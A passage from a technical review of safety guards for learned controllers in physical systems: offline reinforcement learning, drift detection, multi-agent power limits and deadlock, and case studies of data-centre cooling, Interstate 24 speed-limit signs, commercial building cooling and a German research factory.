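Here ∇c is the slope of the predicted cost with respect to the action, and η is the step size. A variant called a Newton step divides the slope by the curvature instead of multiplying it by η. Suppose the predicted cost is (a − 3)² + 1 and the policy proposes 5. The slope is 4, so a gradient step with η = 0.1 gives 4.6. The curvature is 2, so a Newton step gives 5 − 4/2 = 3, the action with the lowest predicted cost.

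Durkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated polymer reactor that gives off heat. The controller adjusts the initiator feed and the coolant temperature every half hour for 100 hours. Above about 365 kelvin, the reaction can run away. For each of three tasks, they recorded 100 runs of conventional controllers with randomly chosen settings. They trained one policy by behaviour cloning and another by implicit Q-learning (IQL), which computes its value targets only from recorded actions. In the table, a score of 0 is the reward of the worst recorded run and 100 is that of the best.

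| Controller | Start-up | Change to lower concentration | Change to higher concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded runs, average | 39.4 | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 |
| Cloning with correction | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| IQL | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 |
| IQL with correction | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 |

The correction greatly improved the weak policy and barely changed the strong one. In start-up, it slightly lowered IQL's average but raised its worst run from 72.7 to 81.1. An ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately, with an average error of 0.47 compared with 2.20, but its corrections worked less well. The two networks often gave opposite directions for changing the coolant temperature to lower the cost.

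Despite its name, the method does not enforce a safety limit. The cost measures distance from the targets, and a step that lowers it may still leave the action in a dangerous range. The step size also needed tuning because large steps made the reactor overshoot, and Durkin and colleagues had a simulator for this. The cost network learns from the log, so it can be wrong about unrecorded actions for the same reasons a Q-value can.

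Convexity is a limitation when two different actions are safe but the one between them is not. For example, a cart can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but a convex cost cannot be higher for going straight than for both turns. The simulation had only one controller, so it did not test this kind of choice between agents.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions and drift

Other guards detect conditions in which the policy may be unreliable. One kind scores how unfamiliar each observation is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score can be the distance to the nearest observation in the log, or the disagreement between several networks trained on the log. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) builds the uncertainty of a learned dynamics model into a safety filter, which steers the system away from unfamiliar regions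 before it enters them.

Raising a detector's alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Suppose a detector checks each of ten cooling units every five minutes and wrongly raises an alarm in 1% of normal checks. That makes about 29 false alarms a day. If one check in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar and the detector catches 90% of these, there are about 11 false alarms for every real one, and operators will probably start to ignore the alarms. Separate detectors for each unit miss unfamiliar combinations of normal readings, so at least one detector should take all the units' readings as input.

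Drift is harder to spot because every single observation may look familiar. A drift detector compares outcomes over many events with those expected from the log. In the earlier valve example, the dirty heat exchanger raised the share of warm outcomes from 5% to 20%. Suppose the detector raises an alarm at 4 or more warm outcomes in a batch of 20 openings. If the openings are independent, it will give a false alarm in 1.6% of batches while the exchanger is clean and miss the fault in 41% of batches once it is dirty. With batches of 100 openings and a threshold of 11, false alarms fall to 1.1% and misses to 0.6%, but each batch takes about four days to collect if the valve opens once an hour.

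### An alarm needs somewhere to go

A monitor usually responds to an alarm by handing control to a fallback controller, such as the fixed rule that ran the plant before. This helps only if the fallback can still bring the system to safety. A system can be within all its limits when it is already too late for any controller to keep it there. The earlier cart, travelling at 2 metres per second, needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor takes half a second to react, the cart covers another metre, so the danger must be detectable at least 3 metres before the line. A cooling plant has the same problem, but more slowly, because a room that is already heating quickly may pass its limit before the chillers reach full power.

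Two of the guards that Schoellig and colleagues describe check at every step that the system can still be kept safe. A predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's proposed action, obeys every limit and ends in a small region where a simple controller is known to be safe. Model predictive shielding needs less computation. It simulates the policy's action followed by a fixed backup policy, and if the backup could no longer keep the system safe after that action, it applies the backup immediately instead. Both guards need a good model of the plant, and drift makes that model wrong too.

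Such checks can slow a system down. *SAFTER* (2026) tested a filter based on recoverability in simulated environments that the robot had not seen in training. The robot succeeded more often, but its successful runs generally took longer than those with filters that used only the current state.

When a system has several agents, engineers must also decide which ones switch to the backup policy. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes earlier work in which only some of the agents need to switch. This preserves more of the new policies' performance, but it creates a mix of old and new controllers that engineers should test before the handover. Setting a separate threshold for returning to the new policy, well inside the safe range, prevents a unit from alternating between the two controllers every few minutes.

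### Two pumps and one power limit

Guards that work for a single agent can fail when several agents act at once. Suppose two pumps share a supply of 100 kilowatts and each draws 40. The guard on each pump measures the other's draw at 40 and allows its own pump to rise to 60. If both rise at once, the total is 120, which exceeds the supply. Each guard applies its rule correctly to an accurate reading, but that reading is out of date as soon as the other pump's draw changes.

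Each guard could instead assume the worst about its neighbour. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives such a filter for robots whose neighbours may not cooperate, which accepts an action only if the barrier condition would hold whatever the neighbour did. If either pump could jump to 60, each guard would hold its own pump at 40 and a fifth of the supply would go unused. The table compares three ways to do better, starting with both pumps at 40.

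| Arrangement | Both want 60 kW | One wants 70, the other 30 | Communication | Main points of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares of 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 30 | None | Shares that are out of date when the supply changes |
| Decisions in sequence | 60 and 40 | 60 and 30, then 70 and 30 in the next round | One message from each pump, in order | A lost message, or a pump that fails during its turn |
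| Joint filter | 50 and 50 | 70 and 30 | Every reading and proposal, at every step | The filter's computer, the network and late data |

Fixed shares are the most robust arrangement and often the most wasteful. Yang and Yoshida's shields generalise them by giving each agent a set of actions such that every combination is safe. If each pump can run at 40, 50 or 60, six of the nine combinations are within the limit. The largest such sets allow each pump to run at 40 or 50, which rules out the safe pairs of 40 with 60.

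If the pumps decide in turn, they can use the whole supply, but the first gets all the power it requests and the second gets only what is left, so the order should rotate or follow need. A pump that misses a message must not raise its power. Suppose the first pump rises to 60 and its message is lost. If the second stays at 40, the total is 100, but if it relies on the old reading, it also rises to 60 and the total is 120 again. Waiting for turns also takes longer with more agents.

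A joint filter finds the pair of settings within the limit that is nearest to the two proposals. If the proposed pump settings are 60 and 45, the total is 5 too high and the filter takes 2.5 from each. It makes equal cuts even if one pump has the more urgent job, unless engineers weight the two terms differently. The pumps also need a rule for when the filter's computer fails, and fixed shares are the obvious choice.

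Choi and colleagues show how two cooperating agents can do without a central computer. Each agent solves the same joint problem and carries out its own part of the answer. This depends on both having the same inputs. Suppose both pumps request 60, but the first has the second's request wrongly recorded as 40. The first rises to 60, the second computes the correct answer of 50, and the total is 110 instead of 100.

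The joint problem also grows quickly with the number of robots. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports that a joint barrier filter for simulated robots took 0.3 milliseconds per step with three robots, which form three pairs, and 16.9 milliseconds with twenty, which form 190. The robots acted every 50 milliseconds, so with twenty robots the filter used about a third of each step, not counting the time needed to collect every robot's state. Such a delay would hardly matter in a large cooling plant with five-minute steps, but it might in a robot fleet.

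### When every pair is safe but the group is not

Checking agents in pairs takes less computation than checking all of them together, but it can fail. Choi and colleagues show why in a simulation of three air taxis. Each pair started in a position from which the two could have avoided each other. All three tried to keep clear but still came too close, because turning away from one aircraft meant turning towards another.

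Choi and colleagues train the agents in a simulator, with a penalty for approaching others when more than one is nearby. In operation, each agent's filter deals only with its most urgent neighbour. When eight simulated drones crossed between two lines, this method had no near-collisions, while drones using two other methods were too close together in about 9% of the recorded time steps. In simulated traffic of air taxis, which cannot stop in mid-air and can turn only slowly, near-collisions occurred in 0.02% of time steps where eight routes merged and 0.06% where two crossed. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their formal guarantee covers pairs and not larger groups.

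They also flew three small drones through two shared waypoints. The drones took 12.95 seconds with policies trained with the filter and 25.29 seconds with policies trained without it. The second flight took longer because the filter kept one drone away from the others and that drone missed its first waypoint. A guard can therefore nearly double the time a job takes when the policy hasn't learned to work with it. An external camera system supplied the positions and one laptop ran all three policies, so the test did not cover faulty onboard sensors or limited communication range.

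### How guards push policies off the log

An offline-trained policy faces a similar problem if its log was recorded without the guard running. Each correction by the guard moves the system to a state that the policy's own action would not have produced, and that the log may not cover. The policy's next proposed action is then less reliable, so the guard may have to correct it too.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this on a real robot arm in *Intervention-Robust VLA*. They trained two models to imitate human demonstrations of two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer. Nothing blocked the direct path in the demonstrations. The researchers then placed an obstacle in that path and made 20 attempts with each combination. Without a filter, the arm hit the obstacle every time, though it sometimes still completed the task. With a barrier filter, it never hit the obstacle.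 The table shows how often the arm completed the task.

| Model and task | No filter | Filter | Filter, varied demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| First model, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% |
| Second model, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| Second model, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% |

There were as many varied demonstrations as standard ones, but in the varied ones people guided the arm along curved paths or to the left or right, still with no obstacle in the way. The filter's detours then led to places covered by the model's training data. The filter was still needed, because without it the first model avoided the obstacle in only 80% of sponge attempts, and in 50% when the obstacle was unfamiliar. Each figure comes from 20 attempts on a single arm, so small differences mean little, but the first model's drop to one success in 20 on both tasks is hard to attribute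 to chance.

The problem can spread in a multi-agent plant. If a guard holds one pump at 50 kilowatts when its policy would have set it to 60, the other agents also see pressures that their policies do not account for. Engineers should therefore record every intervention. If a guard changes a third of all actions, it does much of the controlling, and estimates of the policy's performance based on the logs no longer describe the running system. A rising rate of intervention can also be an early sign of drift.

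Those records also matter for the next round of training. Gadipudi and colleagues trained simulated robots behind a joint filter, using a standard online method that attributed the results of the corrected actions to the policy's original proposals. Unsafe proposals therefore looked harmless. Without the filter, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes, compared with 8.0% for policies trained with IQL on the executed actions. A log from a guarded plant should contain both the proposed and the executed action, and the learner should treat the executed one as the cause of what followed.

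Even the better policies collided in every episode when the team grew from three robots to sixteen, because the filter had kept crowded near-collisions out of the data. Gadipudi and colleagues created such situations artificially and trained the policy to copy the filter's outputs. The resulting policies, running with limited sensing and no filter, had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with one or three robots. They then flew three or five small drones, also without the filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact. In simulation with twenty robots at random positions, 3.3% of episodes still had a collision, so engineers have good reason to keep the filter running where they can, even after the policy has learned to imitate it.

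### Deadlock

Guards can also keep a system safe by halting it. Suppose two carts meet in an aisle, and each cart's filter forbids any move that brings them too close together. The safe action nearest to "drive forward" may be to stand still, so both carts stop. Their observations then stay the same, so both policies keep proposing "drive forward" and the carts remain stuck.

Deadlock is common enough that researchers plan for it. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) reports deadlock with every barrier method it tested in a long experiment with several vehicles. Its remedy detects when two vehicles keep similar headings for one second, then steers them apart for another second. The steering commands still pass through the safety filter. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) defines a deadlocked robot as one that has stopped before reaching its goal, and prevents deadlock with the smallest velocity change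 that avoids it. Its proof assumes that no two robots have the same velocity.

Rostomyan and colleagues address deadlock within the filter by specifying how readily each robot yields to each of the others. They derive conditions under which deadlock cannot occur and test the method in simulation. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) covers teams of different kinds of robots but leaves coordination to avoid deadlock for future work.

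A deadlock among carts mostly wastes time. It is more serious when waiting is dangerous, as it is for the air taxis, or for cooling units that each wait for another to release power while the room heats up. A timer can detect that the agents have stopped making progress and give one of them priority in a fixed order. The others can yield only if they have a safe way to do so, such as a side aisle for a cart or enough spare cooling for a unit to reduce its power.

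## What deployments on real systems have shown

In 2024, a centralised policy trained only on operating logs ran cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. In the same year, 67 learned controllers began controlling the speed-limit signs on a busy highway in Tennessee. These controllers relied on local information, but they were trained in a simulator rather than on logs.

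### A data centre cooled by a policy trained on logs

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the cooling trials. The two rooms house the servers of a large video-sharing website. One has 11 air-cooling units and the other has 10. Each unit has a fan speed and a chilled-water valve to set, so the room with 11 units has 22 control variables. Previously, each unit had its own PID controller, a standard feedback loop that responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

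One policy replaced these separate loops. Every five minutes, it reads about 80 measurements from a room and sets all the units under its control. This makes it a single agent with a large action rather than a team of agents. The coordination failure of the two carts in the aisle cannot occur, because the same network chooses every setting at once. However, the policy needs data from the whole room, and one fault can affect every unit.

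Joint control can save energy because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Two fans at 80% speed use about 16% less power than one at 100% and one at 60%, although the total speed is the same. Separate PID loops cannot find this balance.

The logs covered 20 months in one room (about 180,000 records) and 15 months in the other (about 140,000). The PID controllers were the behaviour policy, and operators had seldom changed their temperature targets, so the recorded fan speeds and valve openings covered a narrow range. Zhan and colleagues considered this too little data for most offline methods, and added knowledge of physics to compensate.

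### The physics-based model

The model represents the room as a graph whose nodes are the sensors and cooling units. Engineers link each sensor to nearby sensors and units, so the network doesn't have to learn from limited data which units affect which aisles.

The model also compresses each state s into a shorter description z, and learns to predict changes in both directions of time. One part, f, predicts the change from z to the next description z′. Another part, g, starts from z′ and predicts the change back. Training penalises any departure from

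f(z, a) = −g(z′, a)

If f predicts that one number in the description will rise by 0.3 in a step, g must predict that it falls by 0.3 when the step is reversed. This requires the two learned models' predictions for the same step to be consistent, but it doesn't require heat to flow backwards in the room.

The policy π is then trained to maximise

w Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − L(s, π(s))

The first two terms balance value against imitation, as described under conservative training. The third, L, measures how much f and g disagree about the policy's proposed action. It can discourage a strange action even where the log has no similar one to imitate. But f and g learn from the same log, so they may agree on a wrong prediction.

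### Safety terms in the reward

The reward combines energy use and temperature:

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ fₘ³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + e^(Tₙ − 25)) − β₃ Σ oₘ − β₄ Σ ln(1 + e^(Lₘ − ρ))

- fₘ and oₘ are the fan speed and valve opening of unit m.
- Tₙ is the temperature at sensor n in the cold aisles, from which the servers draw air. The limit is 25°C.
- Lₘ is the temperature of the air leaving unit m, and ρ is a limit chosen with the site's engineers.
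- r₀ keeps the reward positive, and the β weights bring the four terms to a similar scale.

The temperature penalty begins below the limit, which encourages the policy to keep temperatures some distance from it. When calculated in degrees Celsius, the penalty from one cold-aisle sensor, before weighting, is 0.13 at 23°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 2.13 at 27°C.

However, these terms penalize overheating but do not forbid it, so a large enough energy saving could outweigh the penalty for a brief violation. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that reward penalties may not ensure safety in some special conditions, and propose a method with explicit constraints as future work.

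### How the policy took control

To choose among trained policies, the team used off-policy evaluation and inspected the actions each policy proposed without carrying them out. The data centre's operator at first let the policy control only four units in each room, while the PID controllers continued to run the rest. After those trials succeeded, the policy controlled six units and then all of them.

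During operation, software removes faulty sensor readings and averages the policy's current output with its previous four. If the policy raises a fan from 60% to 80%, the unit receives 64%, 68%, 72%, 76% and then 80%, twenty minutes after the first change. The averaging prevents abrupt swings but delays the response to a sudden rise in heat. The paper describes no fallback controller that would take over automatically if the room became too warm.

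### What the 2,000 hours measured

Zhan and colleagues ran the system for over 2,000 hours between January and December 2024 and report no violation of the safety or operating limits. The table shows the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Controller | Room with 11 units | Room with 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| PID, two days in May | 4.42 and 4.32 | 6.03 and 6.04 |
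| Policy on four units, three days in May | 3.62, 3.68 and 3.63 | 5.16, 5.18 and 5.19 |
| Policy on six units, six days in September | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| Policy on all units, autumn | 3.40 | 4.85 |

The reported savings of 14–21% come from these figures. The 20% and 21% are from the runs with every unit under the policy, which lasted 55 and 24 hours. By the earlier calculation for trials without a violation, these 79 hours alone are too few to rule out one violation every 26 hours. They matter most for detecting faults that appear only when no PID controller is left to compensate.

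The PID results in the table come from daytime periods in May, while the runs with all units took place in October and November and included nights. The researchers selected periods with similar server loads, which removes one source of bias. They also examined the hours just before and after the policy took over all the units. The energy ratio fell significantly while the temperature of the incoming water stayed stable, so the season is unlikely to explain the whole saving.

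In a longer comparison in the room with ten units, the policy controlled four units for 14 days, and PID control then resumed for the next 14. The policy used less energy than PID control at every level of server load, and both controllers kept the cold aisles below 25°C. The policy kept the hot aisle close to 30°C, whereas under PID control the hot aisle's temperature clustered around 29°C and 31.5°C.

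The percentages apply only to the units in the server rooms. In the room with ten units, their average power fell from about 37 kilowatts to 30, a saving equal to roughly 1% of the servers' consumption. The policy slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider, which could shift work to the chillers elsewhere in the building. The researchers found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water, but these measure the chillers' electricity use only indirectly.

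The trials cover one data centre. Zhan and colleagues' project page describes the same experiments and says that the team is building an industrial AI company, but it reports no later deployment.

### The comparison on 22 servers

The operator would not allow riskier algorithms in the production rooms, so the researchers built a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They recorded 61 days of operation, trained several controllers on the log, and tested each one for six hours at low, medium and high server load. Each controller adjusted one temperature setting every two minutes, and the cold-aisle limit was a stricter 22°C.

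The policy with the physics-based model never exceeded the limit. Two other controllers, the conservative method CQL and a cooling algorithm designed for learning in a simulator but retrained on the log, exceeded it so often that the researchers judged them unacceptable. The CQL result is rare evidence from real equipment that caution about unfamiliar actions does not by itself keep a system within its limits.

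The safety result of this test is clearer than the energy ranking, on which Zhan and colleagues contradict themselves. They write that the two unsafe methods used less energy, but also that their own policy had the highest energy efficiency at every load.

The researchers also multiplied the weight on the cold-aisle penalty by five and by ten. In these short runs, no version exceeded the limit, and energy use barely changed. At high load, for instance, the ratio of cooling to server energy was 26.9% with the default weight and 26.1% with ten times that weight. Because the testbed had only one cooling unit, the researchers could not test whether several units would coordinate.

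### Speed limits on Interstate 24

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the highway system, which covers 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. Signs stand about half a mile apart, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound. Every 30 seconds, the system sets the limit on each sign to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour (mph), mainly to warn drivers of slow traffic ahead.

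Each sign is an agent with five inputs: the traffic speed and density near it and near the next sign upstream, and the limit that the next sign downstream (in the direction of traffic) has just set. The signs set their limits in sequence, starting with the one furthest downstream, so each receives its neighbour's limit before setting its own. All use copies of the same network.

This makes the decisions local, but one program at the traffic management centre receives the sensor data and calculates all 67 limits, so the signs don't need to exchange messages. The deployment therefore provides little evidence of how separate controllers would cope with an unreliable network.

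The policy was trained in a traffic simulator, not on logged data. Eight agents learned by trial and error on a simulated seven-mile road where a busy on-ramp caused a jam. The researchers assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs. They then tested the policy, without retraining it, on a simulated version of the 17-mile westbound road with 34 agents.

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared traffic observations from ten simulated runs and ten real days. The simulated runs closely resembled one another and the real days varied more, but the difference between simulation and reality was larger than the variation within either set.

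Before the policy went live on 8 March 2024, the researchers ran it on live sensor data in the open-loop test mentioned earlier and revised the algorithm until its behaviour was satisfactory. New software versions still spend about a month in a test environment with live data, then pass acceptance tests before they are used on the road. By December 2024, the team had taken 16 releases through this process. The system was still operating in March 2025.

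### Four constraints and how the system enforces them

The road authorities set four operating constraints, which the software enforces with an action mask and three guards.

A federal manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph between neighbouring signs that warn of slowing traffic, so an action mask removes any speed more than 10 mph above the one shown on the next sign downstream. If that sign shows 40, the agent can choose 30, 40 or 50.

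**Speed matching.** The traffic management centre wanted speed limits that it could easily explain to drivers, so the limits must stay close to the actual traffic speed. A guard corrects the policy's two extreme choices, 30 and 70 mph. If the policy chooses 30 while traffic is moving at 47 mph, the guard rounds the measured speed up to the next multiple of ten and shows 50, unless the step-down rule requires a lower limit. It makes a similar correction when the policy chooses 70 in dense traffic.

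Some stretches of road have a permanent limit of 65 or 55 mph, and operators can set a temporary one for roadworks. If the chosen speed is above the local maximum, a guard lowers it to that maximum.

A guard prevents isolated peaks in the posted speeds. If consecutive signs showed 30, 60 and 50, the 60 would lead drivers to expect a recovery that lasts only half a mile, so the guard lowers it to match a neighbouring sign. The 2025 paper uses the higher neighbour, giving 30, 50, 50, whereas the 2024 paper uses the lower, giving 30, 30, 50.

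The local maximum applies after the action mask, so it can lower one sign from 60 to 55 mph while the sign before it still shows 70, a drop of 15 mph. The traffic centre's own software checks the final list of limits again before posting it, which provides some protection against such conflicts.

The speed-matching rule also limits what a learned policy can achieve. It gives the Nashville policy a safer but narrower task, because it rules out dissolving a jam by slowing the traffic approaching it. According to Zhang and colleagues, an algorithm based on the theory of traffic waves used that strategy on a Dutch motorway and resolved nearly 80% of the waves for which it was active.

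### How often the guards intervened

Over the first six months, the system made about 34 million decisions. The table shows how often the policy's choice reached the road without a guard correcting it.

| Direction and time | All signs | Signs without a lower local maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all day | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| Westbound, morning peak | 78.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, all day | 87.4% | 97.6% |
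| Eastbound, afternoon peak | 84.4% | 86.5% |

Most of the guard's corrections enforced the local speed limit. All the agents share a network that was trained on a road with a 70 mph limit, so where the limit is lower, the network still chooses 70 whenever traffic is light, and the guard lowers it to the local limit. This mismatch is harmless, and leaving it to the guard was simpler than training a separate policy for those signs.

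The 98% figure overstates the policy's independence because traffic flows freely for much of the day, when the right speed limit is simply 70. During the eastbound peak, the guards changed more than one decision in eight, even on signs with the normal maximum. These figures also leave out the action mask's effect, so they don't show how often it removed the policy's preferred speed.

Zhang and colleagues cite the high percentages as evidence that the policy is robust to differences between the simulator and the road. The percentages show that the policy's choices usually met the operating rules, but not whether the signs warned drivers at the right moment.

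### Warnings that depend on who measures them

The researchers used 276 cameras that track individual vehicles on about four miles of the road. They simulated cars driving through the recorded traffic and counted a warning as correct if a sign showed 30 mph just before a car slowed below that speed. They counted a warning as false if the car never slowed to 40 mph or less before the next sign. The test covered seven westbound signs during the morning peak on 15 weekdays in June 2024.

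| Algorithm | Sensors supplying the algorithm | Sensors used for evaluation | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Roadside radar | Roadside radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned policy | Roadside radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older rules | Roadside radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, average of all lanes | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, each lane separately | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

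The policy missed 2% of the slowdowns when measured on the system's own radar, but 11.4% when measured on the cameras. The policy receives radar data averaged over 90 seconds and all lanes, so a short slowdown can disappear from both the policy's input and the evaluation. An operator who judges a controller by the sensors that feed it will therefore tend to overlook the events that the controller cannot detect. A cooling plant has the same problem if a hot spot forms between its temperature sensors.

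The learned policy still did considerably better than the older rules, missing fewer than half as many warnings. However, the older rules ran only in the open loop during this test, without controlling the signs, so the comparison used traffic that the learned policy's signs had already influenced. This unequal comparison probably matters less for a warning system than it would for a cooling plant, especially if few drivers obey the signs.

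Replacing the radar input with camera data raised correct warnings by another 5.4 percentage points without any change to the policy. This result also comes from recorded data, not live operation.

The system also reacted quickly to unusual congestion, such as the queue behind a crash. Across 546 such events that the researchers labelled by hand, the learned policy responded on average less than a minute after the congestion began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older rules. Reports in the traffic centre's database came more than nine minutes after it began. Some staff now check the cameras when the signs change unexpectedly.

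### The crash figures

The summary of the 2025 paper states that the system reduced the crash rate by 26%. This figure comes from comparing the year before the signs began operating on 20 June 2023 with the year after. Zhang and colleagues call the signs "active" when they show less than the maximum speed. For the year before, the researchers ran old sensor data through the algorithm to determine when the signs would have been active.

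| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The total did not fall. The 26% appears to be the sum of the 14% decrease and the 12% increase, which assumes that crashes would have risen by 12% everywhere without the signs. Even under that assumption, the percentages should not be added, and dividing 0.86 by 1.12 gives the correct reduction of about 23%.

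The reasoning is also doubtful, because some crashes may just have been counted in a different row. If the signs were active for fewer hours in the second year, the active row would have fewer crashes and the inactive row more, even if the signs prevented none. The two changes, −2.6 and +2.9 crashes a month, nearly cancel. Traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%, but other changes on the road could explain a difference of that size.

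The difference could also be due to chance. The active rows correspond to about 221 and 190 crashes a year, and if crashes occur independently, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Secondary crashes, which happen in the congestion caused by an earlier crash, fell from about 86 to 43 a year. This fall is more convincing because it would be very unlikely by chance, although one accident can cause several secondary crashes, which makes the yearly count more variable.

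None of these figures isolates the effect of the learned policy. The older rules controlled the signs until 8 March 2024, so the policy was live for only about 3.4 months of the second year, and the analysis combines both algorithms. The wider road project also includes lane closures around blockages and adjusted traffic signals on nearby roads. The results, which the researchers describe as preliminary, suggest at most that variable speed limits helped on this road, whatever algorithm set them.

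### Cooling two buildings with daily retraining

DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane ran cooling trials that combined logged data with live learning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. One was a university campus, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

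One agent chose 12 settings for the chiller plant every five minutes. Its networks first learned from the existing controller's logs, then retrained daily on all the data collected so far. The agent sometimes chose an action partly to learn more about its uncertain outcome. The savings therefore came from a policy trained partly on data from its own operation, so they don't show how well the initial offline version would have performed.

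The training method avoided much of the extrapolation problem. The networks predicted the actual energy use over a fixed period after each recorded action, so the training targets contained no estimated values of future actions. The networks also predicted 24 quantities with operating limits, such as temperatures.

At each step, the agent considered 100,000 actions and rejected any whose predicted value, plus a margin for uncertainty, exceeded a limit. Suppose the chilled water must stay below 8°C. If the networks predict 7.4°C on average with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the margin is two standard deviations, the total is 8.2°C and the agent rejects the action. Exploratory actions had to pass the same test. This filter depends on accurate predictions, so the building management system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment.

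Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the agent and Trane's controller, so both operated under similar weather and changes in demand. This comparison is fairer than testing one controller in May and the other in November, but one day's cooling could still affect the next day's results by leaving the building warmer or cooler.

### When the savings stayed in the simulator

A published failure shows how much can change between a simulator and real equipment. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a trial at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. One agent controlled a boiler, a heat store, and two gas-fired units that produce heat and electricity. It was trained in a simulator calibrated with measurements from the site. Over a two-day check, the simulator's electricity total was within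 6% of the real one, and its gas total was within 5%.

| | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Real plant: rules | Real plant: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |

In simulation, the learned controller reduced costs by 18%. On the real plant, it cost about 4% more to run than the rule-based controller and supplied heat less reliably. Each controller ran on the plant for only three days, and the tests started from different conditions, so the 4% difference may be due to chance. The failure to achieve the expected saving is less likely to be due to chance.

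Contrary to its designers' intentions, the agent kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never used the second heat-and-power unit, so it did not exploit changes in the electricity price. Lademann and colleagues point to missing forecasts, the reward weighting and the discount factor as likely causes. These are faults in how the engineers posed the problem, and training on logs would not automatically fix them.

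If the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range, the plant fell back on its rule-based controller until the temperature recovered. Local controllers operated the pumps and valves throughout. The learned policy could therefore perform poorly without endangering the plant.

Lademann and colleagues plan to try offline training next to reduce their reliance on a simulator. They also review related work on industrial energy systems, including cooling at chemical and pharmaceutical plants and a multi-agent controller for an industrial park. Those examples ran only in simulation.

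### Training route and decentralisation compared

| System | Training | Who makes the decisions | Comparison on the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre in China | Logs only | One policy for up to 11 units | Separate periods under PID control |
| DeepMind and Trane buildings | Logs, then daily retraining with exploration | One agent with 12 settings | Alternating days |
| Darmstadt factory | Simulator | One agent for four devices | Separate three-day runs |
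| Interstate 24 | Simulator | 67 agents with local inputs, run by one program | Older rules in the open loop; crashes before and after |

None of these deployments combines training on logs alone with separately acting agents, the combination with the most risks described in the earlier sections. Even together, their successes do not show that this combination would work. In the data-centre trials, an offline-trained policy controlled real equipment, but it used a central network and so did not have to coordinate independent choices. The Nashville signs show that many agents with local inputs can work together, but these agents were trained together in a simulator and so did not depend on the joint actions in a log.

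Experiments with vehicles come closer to physical decentralisation. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2022 test that put learned controllers in 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 to smooth traffic. The study's title describes the algorithms as single-agent, so the cars ran copies of an individually trained controller rather than controllers trained as a team. Several of the study's researchers also used recorded vehicle trajectories to train a cruise controller without a calibrated traffic simulator, and tested it in cars on a highway. Recorded traffic can supply realistic situations, but it may not include the controller's own actions and rewards.

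The small drones flown by Gadipudi and colleagues, described in the previous section, acted on limited local information, but they had learned in simulation. Controllers that act on such information and were trained on logged data may be deployed in traffic signals, power networks or warehouse fleets, but the cases here provide no direct evidence of how they would perform.

Published trials may also give too favourable a picture, because operators have little reason to publicise a controller they switched off. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) counted 28 studies of control methods in their review of data-centre research, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*. Eighteen tested their method only in simulation, and five tested it on physical hardware or at a production site. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts are approximate.

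## Legal duties, safety standards and responsibility for deployment

In the deployments described so far, the operators and the authorities they worked with decided when a learned controller was ready. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 will set some of the conditions for deployment by law. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the test for that category and the dates when the duties begin.

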